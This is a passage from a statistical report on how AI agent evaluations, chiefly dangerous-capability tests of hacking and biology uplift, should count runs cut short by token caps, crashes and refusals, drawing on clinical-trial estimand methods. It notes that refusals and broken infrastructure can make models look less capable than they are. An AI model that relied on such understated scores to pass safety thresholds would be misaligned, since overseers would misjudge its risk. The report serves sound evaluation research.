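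|---|---|---|---|
| Able, with frequent interruptions | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| The invented log | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Weak, with no interruptions | 100% | 20% | 20% |

A safety team should worry most about the first system, because its success rate might rise far above 20% if someone removed the interruptions. The size of the increase is uncertain because the runs that finished may have been the easier ones.

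The same arithmetic applies to real data. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, entered AI agents in live capture-the-flag competitions, where contestants break into practice systems to find hidden strings. The models, such as GPT-4.1, are now old, but the accounting is still useful. Of 3,024 attempts, 158 found the string, 700 ended when the agent gave up, 1,296 hit a cost limit, and the execution environment suspended 870. The raw success rate is 5.2%. If giving up counts as finishing, 28.4% of attempts finished and 18.4% of those succeeded. A reader who saw only the 5.2% could easily mistake it for a measure of skill, even though the cost limit or the environment stopped more than two thirds of the attempts.

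The product needs an extra term if graders also score the work that unfinished runs leave behind. In the invented log, six successes among the 100 unfinished runs would add 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03.

Whether a run finishes also depends partly on chance. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that 80.7% of runs on four tasks finished and the rest ran out of budget. On every task, many configurations finished some runs but not others with the same set-up. With only a few runs per task, the raw success rate reflects luck in finishing as well as luck in solving.

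### Three answers from the same log

An evaluator may not want infrastructure faults to count against the system. Removing the 30 faulted runs leaves 40 successes out of 170, or 23.5%. This makes the estimand hypothetical for faults, though it is still composite for caps and refusals. It is now the share of runs that would succeed if there were no infrastructure faults. The 23.5% is a fair estimate of that share only if the 30 lost runs would have succeeded about as often as the other 170. About seven of them would then have succeeded, giving 47 out of 200, which is again 23.5%.

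Worst-case bounds avoid that assumption. The rate is 20% if all 30 lost runs would have failed, and 35% (70 out of 200) if all 30 would have succeeded. The gap between the bounds always equals the share of runs with unknown outcomes, here 15 percentage points.

In well-run experiments the bounds can be very close together. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) describes a software-repair experiment with 720 assigned runs, one of which had no valid outcome because the agent kept requesting a tool that the planning stage prohibited. Counting that run as a success instead of a failure moved the estimated effect by 0.42 percentage points. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) had scores for 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs in a set of additional experiments, so bounds on an overall success rate would be about half a point apart. If an evaluator lost 27% of runs, the share that *Benchmarks as Software*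 filtered out as infrastructure errors, the bounds would be 27 points apart.

ICH also mentions "tipping point" analysis, which finds how far an assumption would have to be wrong to change the conclusion. Suppose a laboratory's capability threshold is a success rate of 25%. The system in the invented log would reach it if ten of the 30 lost runs (33%) had succeeded. That rate is plausible, since it lies between the 23.5% among the other 170 runs and the 40% among runs that finished. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. Even with no lost runs, 40 successes in 200 independent runs would give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 26%.

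### What speaks for the rate

Like any composite strategy, the raw rate requires no guess about what an unfinished run would have done. It is also hard to inflate by dropping runs, because every run stays in the denominator. An evaluator who left out the 50 capped runs would report 26.7%, and one who also left out the refusals and faults would report 40%. Zhu and colleagues follow the same principle in an experiment where agents receive a correction to their instructions partway through a task. In 31 of 360 runs, the agent never got far enough to receive it. Zhu and colleagues kept those runs in the denominator because getting that far depends on the agent, and excluding them would leave a different, self-selected group of runs for each model. Two models that had completed none of the baseline tasks accounted for 23 of the 31 runs.

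This protection is incomplete if evaluators count only the runs that started, since a run that failed during setup may never appear in the log. *From Evidence to Action* avoids the problem by measuring coverage against planned runs. Its paired comparison of scaffolds includes every planned run and counts any without a score as unsuccessful.

The raw rate is most useful for a deployed system when the interruptions in the evaluation would also occur in use. A company might want to know how often its security agent will find a flaw when running on the company's servers with its normal spending limit. Anthropic's engineers have noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because model providers respond more slowly under heavy traffic, though they have not measured this formally. The company would experience the same slowdowns, so it has no reason to remove them from the estimate.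 ICH similarly warns that preventing interruptions that normally occur in clinical practice can make a trial less representative of that practice.

For dangerous capabilities, the equivalent question is what a member of the public could do with the product as released, with its refusals and usage limits in place.

### Interruptions that an attacker would not face

The raw rate misleads readers who take it as a measure of what the model could do for someone else. An attacker does not have the evaluator's broken container, and may not have its spending cap. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that even if a score accurately measures one combination of model, scaffold and budget, it may not apply in other settings.

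Morgan, White and colleagues (2025), in *Applying the Estimands Framework to Non‐Inferiority Trials*, use the term "trial-specific" intercurrent events for events that occur in a clinical trial but would not occur in routine care. For example, a clinician might fail to give the assigned treatment because they don't know the patient is in the trial. For such events, they recommend a hypothetical strategy, which estimates what would have happened without them. They also recommend that investigators who cannot tell which events are trial-specific define two estimands, one that assumes none of the events are and one that removes all those that might be.

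A crashed container is clearly an evaluation-specific event. A token cap is less clear, because every attacker has some budget but the evaluator rarely knows its size. In that case, an evaluator following Morgan and colleagues would report both the raw success rate under the cap and an estimate for a system without the cap.

The difference can be large enough to matter in security tests. Kirgis and colleagues report that researchers at the research organisation Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. They also report that staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute found they had underestimated models' hacking ability because of refusals. From the scores alone, the staff might have concluded that the models lacked the technical skill.

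At the other extreme, *Big Enough to Break Out*, the study of penetration-testing agents, excludes infrastructure faults, refusals and runs that hit a turn limit while still making progress, because it aims to measure reasoning. Anthropic's models refused in some early runs because the researchers did not yet have approved access for high-risk security work. The raw rate would have counted those refusals as failures to hack.

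### When a low score is the reassuring result

The main objection to the raw rate is that it can make a model look safer than it is. In a drug trial, counting patients who drop out as failures is usually the cautious choice, because it makes it harder for the company to prove that the drug works. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a low score is the evidence that a model is safe, so counting unfinished runs as failures makes that conclusion easier to reach. With a threshold of 25%, the system in the invented log passes at 20%, even though its rate would be 35% if all 30 lost runs had succeeded.

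The raw rate is hard to inflate, but that also matters less in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a laboratory that hopes to stay below a threshold has no reason to raise its score by dropping failed runs. It could gain from a tight token cap or an unreliable cluster, both of which lower the raw rate. This need not be deliberate, since engineers who get the low score they hoped for have less reason to look for broken containers.

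Zhu and colleagues' results include a small example of inactivity passing for good behaviour. The server often failed to recognise Nemotron-3-nano's tool calls, and the model completed no baseline tasks, yet it had a perfect score for obeying the rules on how to carry them out. Because the rules forbade certain actions, a model that did nothing could not break them.

Medicine has a similar problem in non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new treatment is not worse than the standard one by more than a set margin. ICH notes that in these trials an analysis of all randomised patients is "generally not conservative". If patients in both groups stop their assigned treatment or switch to another, the groups' outcomes can become more alike even when the treatments' effects differ. In *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020) likewise find that non-adherence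 often raises the chance of claiming non-inferiority when investigators analyse patients in the groups they were randomised to.

The parallel is closest when a laboratory argues that a new model is no more dangerous than one it has already released. Suppose the older model solves 40% of the runs it finishes and the new one solves 60%. If each finishes half its runs, the raw rates are 20% and 30%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10. If the older model finishes three quarters of its runs and the new one finishes only half because it works for longer, both raw rates are 30% and the gap disappears.

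The analogy is weaker when an evaluation compares a single rate with a threshold, because there is no second group for the results to resemble. A trial's full-set analysis also uses outcomes that investigators measured after patients stopped treatment, whereas the raw rate counts an unfinished run as a failure without any further measurement.

The clinical evidence is also more mixed than ICH's remark might suggest. In TOPPS, a trial re-examined by Morgan and colleagues, including all patients gave a more cautious answer than excluding some. The trial tested whether doctors could give patients with blood cancers platelet transfusions only after signs of bleeding, instead of preventively when platelet counts fell. The new policy would count as non-inferior if it increased the share of patients with a significant bleed by no more than 15 percentage points. With all patients included, the estimated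 increase was 8.4 points (90% confidence interval 1.7 to 15.2), so the trial did not show non-inferiority. After excluding patients whose treatment had departed from the assigned policy, the estimate was 4.5 points (interval −3.0 to 12.0), which did meet the standard. Morgan and colleagues think this probably happened because the exclusions removed a much higher proportion of the new-policy group's bleeding patients than of the other group's.

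A systematic review of antibiotic trials, *Intention-to-treat analysis may be more conservative than per protocol analysis*, found that in 92 of 164 comparisons (56.1%), analysing all patients in their randomly assigned groups gave a more cautious lower confidence limit than analysing only those who had followed the protocol.

The case against the raw rate does not depend on this clinical record. Recording an unknown outcome as a failure can never raise the number of successes, so if the estimand is what the model would do without the evaluator's interruptions, the raw rate can only leave out successes that those interruptions prevented. TOPPS is still a reason not to assume that excluding unfinished runs is the cautious alternative.

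### Correcting the rate with a ledger

Defenders of the raw rate can reply that it does little harm if evaluators also report how the runs ended. Anyone with the invented log can calculate the 23.5% and the bounds of 20% and 35%, and can reject the laboratory's preferred figure. Similarly, ICH asks that trial reports give the number and timing of each intercurrent event in each treatment group.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, partly does this for Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges. It counts refused runs as failures in the raw score and reports the refusal rate beside it. If the invented log were reported this way, a reader could remove the 20 refusals and get 40 out of 180, or 22.2%. This correction depends on correct labels, but the study's software identifies refusals partly by searching for phrases of apology or inability, so it can miss a refusal in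 unusual wording.

A ledger also shows only how runs ended, not whether the unfinished ones would have succeeded. A reader who wants to know the system's ability without caps, refusals or faults has to treat all 100 unfinished runs as unknown. The success rate could then be anywhere from 20% to 70%, a range too wide to settle most decisions.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examined 102 evaluations and found that 79 did not separate running out of budget from failure. Readers of those 79 cannot tell how many of the failures were runs that hit the budget limit.

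## What goes wrong when only finished runs are counted?

Dropping the 100 unfinished runs from the invented log leaves 40 successes among 100 finished runs, so the conditional success rate is 40%, twice the raw rate. This can look like the obvious correction to a reader who worries that caps, refusals and crashes make a model seem less capable than it is.

The conditional rate is the share of finished runs in which the system solved the task. A company whose security agent has just reported a flaw might want this rate, because runs that never produced a report don't affect how much the company should trust this one.

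A safety team usually wants to know how often the system would succeed if nothing cut its runs short. The conditional rate estimates this well only if the unfinished runs would have succeeded about as often as the finished ones. ICH warns that the same assumption "will often be implausible" in trials that stop measuring patients once they quit a treatment, because patients who quit may do better or worse than those who stay.

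### The direction of the error

Let C equal 1 if a run finished and 0 if it did not. Let S equal 1 if the run would succeed when left to finish, and 0 if it would fail. The true rate is the probability that S is 1, written P(S). Evaluators can observe S only in finished runs, so the conditional rate is P(S and C) / P(C). Subtracting the true rate gives the error:

P(S and C) / P(C) − P(S) = [P(S and C) − P(S) × P(C)] / P(C) = Cov(S, C) / P(C)

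The covariance of S and C, Cov(S, C), is positive if runs that would succeed are more likely to finish than runs that would fail, negative if they are less likely to, and zero if both are equally likely to. For a given covariance, the error is larger when fewer runs finish.

The same error can be written in a form that is easier to use:

error = share of runs unfinished × (success rate of finished runs − success rate the unfinished runs would have had)

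Half of the 200 runs in the invented log are unfinished, so its totals can't show whether the conditional rate of 40% is too high or too low. If 20 of the unfinished runs would have succeeded, the true rate is 60 out of 200, or 30%. If 60 of them would have succeeded, the true rate is 50%.

Counting only finished runs overstates the success rate when hard tasks time out. A model that is making no progress tends to keep trying until it reaches the cap, so easy tasks are overrepresented among the finished runs. The same method understates the success rate when success takes longer than failure. A model may submit a wrong password within minutes, whereas a working exploit can take hours of scanning, testing and repair. Caps and crashes are then more likely to cut off runs that would have succeeded than runs that would have failed. Both errors can occur in the same evaluation, and they may not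 cancel out.

When the covariance is negative, the conditional rate and a raw rate that counts unfinished runs as failures are both below the true rate. The conditional rate is never lower than the raw rate, because it divides the same successes by fewer runs, so a safety team could mistake it for the cautious choice.

All of this assumes that S has a value for every run. In medicine, a similar assumption can fail when patients die. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, considers a trial of a drug's effect on quality of life in which some patients die before anyone can measure it. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* treats quality of life after death as undefined rather than as a value that exists but wasn't recorded.

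A crashed run is an easier case because evaluators can at least describe what it would mean to restore the container and let the agent continue. For capped runs and refusals, S has a value only once evaluators specify a hypothetical scenario, such as a larger budget or the same model without its filters.

### A better model that ranks lower

In the quality-of-life example, age affects both whether patients survive and how well they live afterwards. In an evaluation, task difficulty similarly affects both whether a run finishes and whether it succeeds. Counting only finished runs can therefore reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each model attempts 100 easy runs and 100 hard ones.

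| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Easy runs finished | 100 | 100 |
| Easy runs solved | 80 | 85 |
| Hard runs finished | 10 | 100 |
| Hard runs solved | 2 | 30 |
| Conditional success rate | 82 of 110 (74.5%) | 115 of 200 (57.5%) |
| Raw success rate | 82 of 200 (41%) | 115 of 200 (57.5%) |

X's conditional rate is 17 points higher than Y's, even though Y does better on both easy and hard tasks. Y succeeds in 85% of its easy runs, compared with 80% for X, and in 30% of its finished hard runs, compared with 20% for X. X's overall rate is higher because easy runs make up 91% of its finished runs and only half of Y's. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, it could lead a laboratory to put its strongest protections on the wrong model.

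Evaluators can correct the ranking by calculating a conditional rate for each kind of task and averaging those rates, weighted by the planned mix of tasks. X then scores 50% and Y still scores 57.5%. This correction is sound only if X's ten finished hard runs are typical of the other 90, and they may well have been the easiest. Ten runs are also very little data, since two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 51%.

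Published leaderboards can have the same problem. On *Accelerate Bench*, Liu and colleagues report a score of 65.6% for Claude Opus 5.5, which excludes three tasks that safety filters stopped, and 67.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on all 32 tasks. Opus would score 59.4% if the three stopped runs counted as zero and 68.8% if they received the maximum score. Sonnet's score falls between these, so the results don't show which model is better.

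To match Sonnet, Opus would have had to save an average of about 85% of the running time on those three tasks, which means making the programs nearly seven times faster. That is well above its average of 65.6% on the other 29, so Sonnet's lead is plausible but not certain. Opus's second place is more certain, because the next agent, built on GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 49.2%, below the bottom of Opus's range.

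### Why random crashes are not harmless

An evaluator might still think it safe to drop runs that crashed at random. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when analysts may ignore the process that caused data to be missing. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* describes the simplest situation, "missing completely at random", in which every case has the same probability of being missing.

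Machines that fail at a constant hourly rate do not meet this condition, because a long run is more likely than a short one to be interrupted by a failure.

Suppose evaluators start 10,000 runs. Without crashes, half would succeed after five hours and the other half would fail after one hour. Crashes occur at a rate of 0.1 per hour, whatever the agent is doing, so the chance that a run lasts t hours without a crash is e^(−0.1t).

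| | Runs that would succeed | Runs that would fail | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Hours needed | 5 | 1 | |
| Chance of avoiding a crash | 60.7% | 90.5% | |
| Finished | 3,033 | 4,524 | 7,557 |
| Crashed | 1,967 | 476 | 2,443 |

The true rate is 50%. The raw rate is 3,033 out of 10,000, or 30.3%, and the conditional rate is 3,033 out of 7,557, or 40.1%. If the laboratory's capability threshold were 45%, the system would appear to be below it on either rate.

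The crashes were unrelated to how well the agent was working. They removed more successes than failures only because the successes took longer. If the failures had taken five hours and the successes one hour, the conditional rate would have been 59.9%, almost 10 points too high.

### Starting again from scratch

Many evaluators rerun crashed runs instead of dropping them. In this example, rerunning every crashed run until it finishes gives the same 40.1% success rate as dropping them. Each attempt has a 30.3% chance of finishing with a success, a 45.2% chance of finishing with a failure and a 24.4% chance of crashing. The ratio of successes to failures is the same in every round, so further rounds do not change the success rate among finished runs.

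Reruns do solve the problem that put Model X ahead of Model Y. If evaluators repeat each task until a run finishes, hard tasks stay in the results, so the task mix stays as planned. For example, if half the tasks always take five hours and succeed, while the other half always fail after one hour, rerunning would give the correct 50%.

Rerunning crashed runs still leaves a bias when the same task can succeed on one attempt and fail on another. Suppose a run crashes four hours into a successful attack and its replacement starts over. If the replacement goes wrong in the first hour, it will probably finish before the next crash. Reruns therefore keep tasks from being left out, but the finished runs of each task still favor attempts that fail early over those that need longer to succeed.

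The resulting 40.1% is accurate for an attacker whose machines are equally unreliable and who starts again after every crash, but it is too low for an attacker whose machines don't crash.

Reruns can also make worst-case bounds wrong. If evaluators rerun each crashed run once, they end up with about 3,774 successes, 5,629 failures and 597 runs that crashed twice. Counting those 597 first as failures and then as successes gives a range of 37.7% to 43.7%, which does not contain the true rate of 50%. The reruns replaced 1,967 runs that would have succeeded had they not crashed, and many of the new runs failed, so the bounds no longer cover what the original runs would have done. Evaluators who want reliable bounds on the true rate should calculate them from the first attempts.

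Zhu and colleagues, who planned to report bounds after one rerun, have some protection because they rerun with the same random seed. If the system repeats its earlier actions exactly, a run that was interrupted on its way to success will head for the same success again, and the selection disappears. But they found from accidental duplicates that the same seed can produce a different run under another version of the graphics driver. Evaluators who use a model through a commercial provider usually can't count on exact repetition.

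### Recovering the true rate

Resuming crashed runs is the most direct remedy. If the scaffold regularly saves the agent's files, its conversation and the state of its programs, evaluators can restore the last save and let the run continue. An agent that was four hours into an attack then has one hour left, and every run in the example eventually finishes, which gives a success rate of 50%.

Resuming a crashed run from a save works only if the save includes everything the agent was relying on. An open connection to the target machine, for example, may not survive. The resumed run also has to keep its remaining budget rather than get a new one, and evaluators have to resume all the crashed runs, not just those that looked promising. If the agent caused the crash by filling the container's memory, the restored copy may crash again.

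Evaluators who have no saved states can reweight the finished runs, a method called inverse-probability weighting. Each finished run counts for itself and for similar runs that crashed, so its weight is one divided by its chance of finishing. In the example, a success that took five hours has a weight of 1 / 0.607, or about 1.65, and a failure that took one hour has a weight of 1 / 0.905, or about 1.11. The 3,033 finished successes then count as 5,000, and so do the 4,524 finished failures, so the weighted success rate is 50%.

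The evaluators can estimate the crash rate from their log without knowing it beforehand. The log would show about 2,443 crashes in 24,430 hours of running, which is 0.1 per hour. The evaluators need the time of each crash, not just the number of crashes.

Weighting also relies on assumptions. Drury and colleagues describe two conditions for estimating a treatment's effect. Positivity means that every patient had some chance of receiving each treatment. Exchangeability means that the treatment a patient received was unrelated to how that patient would fare under either one, at least after analysts adjust for measured differences. The corresponding conditions for crashed runs are that every kind of run has some chance of finishing, and that among runs that have lasted equally long, the ones that crash had the same prospects as the ones that continue.

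A four-hour time limit would break the positivity condition. None of the five-hour successes would finish, so the evaluators would have no successes to weight, and the estimate would be zero. For the same reason, weighting cannot correct for a fixed token cap if success always takes more tokens than the cap allows.

Crashes that depend on the agent's behaviour break the exchangeability condition. Suppose the successful runs use more tools and crash at 0.2 per hour, while the others still crash at 0.1. The conditional rate is then 28.9%. Weighting with a single crash rate for all runs raises the estimate to 45.2%, which removes most of the error. Evaluators could do better by estimating separate crash rates for heavy and light tool use, if the log records tool use.

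Worst-case bounds require no assumption about why runs crashed. In the original example, with no reruns, the lower bound is the raw rate of 30.3%. The upper bound, which counts all 2,443 crashed runs as successes, is 54.8%. The true rate of 50% is inside this range.

The range can be too wide to use, as with the 20% to 70% for the invented log. For the capture-the-flag attempts that Lee and colleagues recorded, the success rate without the cost limit and the suspensions could be anywhere from 5.2% to 76.9%.

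The economist Charles Manski developed the general theory of such bounds from around 1990. He recommended that researchers first report the range the data allow without any assumption about the missing outcomes, and then show how much each added assumption narrows it. A reader who rejects an assumption can go back to the wider range.

For example, an evaluator might assume that unfinished runs would have succeeded no more often than finished ones, because stuck agents tend to run out of tokens. This assumption lowers the upper bound for the invented log from 70% to 40%. In the crash example, however, the assumption is false, and it would give a range of 30.3% to 40.1%, which excludes the true rate.

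Evaluators can replace an assumption like this with evidence by resuming a random sample of the unfinished runs. In the example, about 80% of the crashed runs would have succeeded, so a sample of 50 should yield about 40 successes. Allowing for ordinary sampling error, the success rate among all the crashed runs would then be between 67% and 89%. That puts the overall rate between about 47% and 52%, compared with 30% to 55% without the sample. The sample needs to be random because staff might otherwise pick runs that seemed close to success.

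### Those who finished and those who would finish

Comparing two conditions is harder still, because each may lose runs or people for different reasons. Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced principal stratification in 2002 for such comparisons. It groups subjects by what would happen to them under both conditions, including the one they weren't assigned to. In a trial that gives some novices an AI model and others only the internet, the four groups are those who would finish in both conditions, only with the model, only without it, or in neither.

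| Stratum | Given the AI model | Given only the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay either way | Stays | Stays |
| Would stay only with AI | Stays | Leaves |
| Would stay only without AI | Leaves | Stays |
| Would leave either way | Leaves | Leaves |

People who complete the trial with AI come from the first two rows, while those who complete it without AI come from the first and third. Comparing completers therefore combines the effect of AI on people who would complete the trial either way with any difference between those who would complete it only with AI and those who would complete it only without AI. ICH calls this kind of comparison "very difficult to justify". It adds that an analysis of people who followed the protocol does not estimate the effect in any principal stratum, because the people being compared may not be similar.

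Counting only finished runs can mislead even when both arms have the same dropout rate. Suppose an internet arm and an AI arm each have 100 novices: 60 stronger ones who succeed 70% of the time and 40 weaker ones who succeed 20% of the time. AI doesn't change anyone's chance of success, so both arms would have a 50% success rate if everybody stayed. In the internet arm, 20 of the weaker novices give up. In the AI arm, the weaker novices stay because the chatbot keeps offering suggestions, but 20 of the stronger ones get bored and leave.

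Both arms lose 20% of their participants. Among those who finish, the success rate is 57.5% with the internet (46 of 80) and 45% with AI (36 of 80). The AI seems to have reduced success by 12.5 percentage points even though it had no effect, and a laboratory could cite the result as evidence that its model is safe.

Researchers nevertheless often cite similar dropout rates as reassurance. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment on persuasion in spoken conversations with AI, analysed 616 of the 870 people who passed its initial check. It found no significant difference in dropout between conditions (p = 0.064) and concluded that the losses were largely random. That conclusion is well supported for 107 of the 254 people lost, because they never opened the application and so never heard the AI. It is less well supported for the other 147, and a p-value of 0.064 is not strong evidence that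 the conditions lost people at the same rate.

*Beyond Access* (2026), a trial of AI help for statistics students, allocated 50 students to three groups and analysed the 37 who had missed fewer than two topic cycles. The groups lost four, five and four students. A test for a difference in loss rates gave p = 1.000, but with so few students it could miss a large difference. The first-week scores of the remaining students also differed between groups by up to 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate gap.

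*Beyond Access* had a useful safeguard in its trial week, which came before students were allocated to groups. Seven more students dropped out that week. Losses before allocation cannot make the groups differ, although they narrow the population to which the results apply. ICH mentions run-in periods like this as a possible way to find patients who can tolerate a treatment before randomising them.

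How much the completers differ between the two arms of a trial probably depends on whether participants know which arm they are in. In a COVID-19 vaccine trial that Drury and colleagues discuss, the main analysis excluded 941 of 30,351 participants, mostly because they missed the second injection or received it at the wrong time. The control group received placebo injections, so participants had few reasons other than side effects to behave differently in the two arms. People in an AI trial can see whether they have a chatbot, and having one may affect how long they keep trying.

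Some statisticians doubt that principal strata are a suitable target. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects that nobody can identify the people the estimate applies to, and that there may be few or none. The estimate also depends on assumptions that no experiment can test, linking what would happen to the same person under two conditions. ICH asks investigators to report, where possible, what proportion of patients belongs to the stratum, which would at least show whether it is large enough to matter.

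Evaluators of AI systems can avoid part of this objection because they can give both systems the same task many times. They can then compare the systems only on tasks that both finish every time, and anyone can check which tasks those are. For Models X and Y, these are the easy tasks, on which Y correctly comes out ahead by 85% to 80%. But this comparison leaves out the hard tasks, which are usually what a safety team cares about most.

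### When novices drop out

We can check how much dropouts matter using the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS mentions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had people with little or no laboratory experience work alone for eight weeks on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with safety classifiers turned off, and 76 to use the internet alone.

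Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The most suggestive result came from one task, growing human cells without contaminating them.

Hong and colleagues based their statistical plan on the ICH framework. Their main analysis includes everyone they randomised and uses a treatment policy strategy for people who left or broke the protocol. A supporting analysis covers the 128 people (by chance, 64 in each arm) who met the attendance requirement, normally at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Subtracting the second analysis from the first gives the other 25 people's results on the cell-growing task.

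| Participants | With AI | Internet only | Difference | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone randomised | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 13.6 points | 0.059 |
| Met the attendance requirement | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 17.2 points | 0.025 |
| Did not meet it | 2 of 13 (15%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | | |

Excluding the 25 raised the success rate in both arms, because few of them had succeeded. The rate rose by 10.9 points with AI and 7.2 points without, so the difference between the arms grew by 3.6 points. This moved the p-value across the conventional limit of 0.05.

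The two analyses give similar estimates, and their 95% confidence intervals largely overlap, running from −1.8 to 28.1 points for everyone and from 1.5 to 31.8 points for those who attended. Only the second interval excludes zero, so a reader who looked only at significance would conclude that AI had a real effect among those who attended but no clear effect among everyone.

Which analysis is more relevant depends on the threat. A determined attacker is unlikely to give up because of a summer job, so a safety team may well care most about people who would persevere with or without AI. The 64 completers in each arm are not necessarily those people. Hong and colleagues found that the completers in the two arms were similar in age, education and previous biology experience, which makes the comparison more credible, but their motivation could still have differed.

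The treatment policy label is also a little misleading here. Someone who left this laboratory had nowhere to continue growing cells, so there was no later result to measure, and counting them as a failure is closer to a composite strategy.

Worst-case bounds can be calculated for the trial too. Of the 25 people who did not meet the attendance requirement, 11 in the AI arm and 10 in the internet arm had not succeeded at growing cells. If all 10 in the internet arm would have succeeded with full attendance and none of the 11 in the AI arm would have, AI's advantage shrinks to 0.4 points. In the opposite case it grows to 27.9 points. AI therefore stays slightly ahead even under the least favourable assumption, although sampling error could account for the lead.

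Hong and colleagues handled the same dropouts differently when they studied how quickly people succeeded. They used a hypothetical strategy, which included each person's data only up to the point they left. Participants with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner (P = 0.02). The method assumes that people who left would have succeeded at the same pace as those still working, and weighting makes the same assumption about crashed runs. The assumption would be wrong if novices left because their cells kept dying.

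## What does a budget-adjusted success rate add?

So far this report has held the token cap fixed, but a budget-adjusted success rate is a function of the cap. Let F(b) be the probability that a run succeeds using at most b tokens. F(b) never falls as b grows, because a run that succeeds within two million tokens has also succeeded within ten million.

Each budget b defines a different treatment, and so a different estimand. The 50 capped runs in the invented log are known failures at any budget up to the cap of two million tokens. To estimate F for larger budgets, evaluators have to run the system for longer or extrapolate.

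Suppose the laboratory resumes the 50 capped runs with a total budget of ten million tokens each, five times the original, and 20 of them succeed. The success rate, excluding the 30 infrastructure faults, rises from 23.5% to 35.3%.

| Tokens allowed per run | Solved, out of 170 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 40 | 23.5% |
| 10 million | 60 | 35.3% |
| No limit | 60 to 90 | 35.3% to 52.9% |

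The success rate in the last row is only 52.9% because the other 80 runs ended without hitting the cap, 60 with a wrong answer and 20 with a refusal. A larger budget would not have changed those outcomes. If the capability threshold is 25%, the system is below it at two million tokens and above it at ten million.

Restarting only the capped runs from scratch would bias the rate, so a laboratory that cannot resume them should start a new set in which every run has the larger budget.

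Long runs also give the success rate at every smaller budget, as long as the log records when each run succeeded. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) plotted success rate against token budget for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. For each run, they recorded the token count at the first correct answer. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, the height of the curve at a given budget is the share of all runs that had a correct answer within that budget.

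Using long runs to estimate success at smaller budgets assumes that the system works the same way whatever its budget. METR (2026), in a note on measures of ability, points out that this holds only if a run depends on what has already happened and not on what the agent expects to happen later. An agent that knows it has ten million tokens might spend the first two million exploring. METR thinks agents should be told their budget, but does not know how large the effect is. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found a related effect of task length. In four experiments on two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in the long and short versions.

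The success rate also depends on what counts as success. McFadyen and colleagues let a system submit up to 999 answers in one run and counted the run as solved if any of them was right. When they scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Counting any right answer suits hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but it suits laboratory protocols less well, because a novice may not be able to tell the right version from the wrong ones.

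Evaluators can measure b in tokens, hours or money, and the choice can change which model looks best. *DecompGym* (2026), an algorithm-design benchmark, plots success against both time and tokens and keeps every problem in the denominator. Across 11 models, the rank correlation between average time and average tokens was only 0.47.

### Giving up and being cut off

Runs that stop early without a success can leave different gaps in the data. For example, an evaluation might include ten runs, each capped at 10 million tokens. Three solve the task, at 2, 4 and 8 million tokens. In four others, the system gives up at 3 million. The evaluators stop the last three at 10 million, while the system is still working.

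Three runs in ten succeeded within ten million tokens, so F(10 million) is 30%. Statisticians call this figure the cumulative incidence.

An evaluator who knows some survival analysis might reach for the Kaplan-Meier estimator instead. It handles "censored" cases, in which observation stopped before the event could occur, by calculating the chance of remaining unsolved at each success and multiplying these chances together. Entering the four abandoned runs as censored gives the following result:

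- At 2 million tokens, one of ten runs succeeds, so 9/10 remain unsolved.
- At 4 million, one of the five runs still going succeeds, so 4/5 of those remain.
- At 8 million, one of four succeeds, so 3/4 remain.

The product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54, so the success rate is 46%. The extra 16 points arise because the method in effect divides the weight of the runs that gave up among the five that carried on, so each of those five counts as 1.8 runs.

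The 46% is an estimate of how often the system would succeed if it never gave up. It assumes that the abandoned runs had the same prospects as the others, which is doubtful if the system gave up because its approach was failing. Without that assumption, the rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

It is still worth knowing whether the system would do better if it persisted, because an attacker can easily write a script that tells it to keep trying. Evaluators can find out by writing the same script. McFadyen and colleagues prompted systems to improve their answer or try another approach after each submission. This raised success by 6 to 17 percentage points over the first submission alone on the five benchmarks where they measured it.

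Infrastructure faults are better candidates for censoring, provided the crashes were unrelated to how the run was going. Suppose two of the four runs gave up at 3 million tokens and the other two crashed just afterwards. The two that gave up count as failures, while the two that crashed would have continued. Redistributing only the crashed runs' weight gives 38%. The Aalen-Johansen estimator, a standard extension of Kaplan-Meier, does this calculation. It would treat a final wrong answer like giving up, since both end the run.

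The two methods give the same result when a fixed limit is the only thing that can end a run without the event. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses Kaplan-Meier curves to show how long agents go before making a claim that ends the episode. Agents that never make the claim are censored at step 20, so the curve at that step gives the share of agents that made it.

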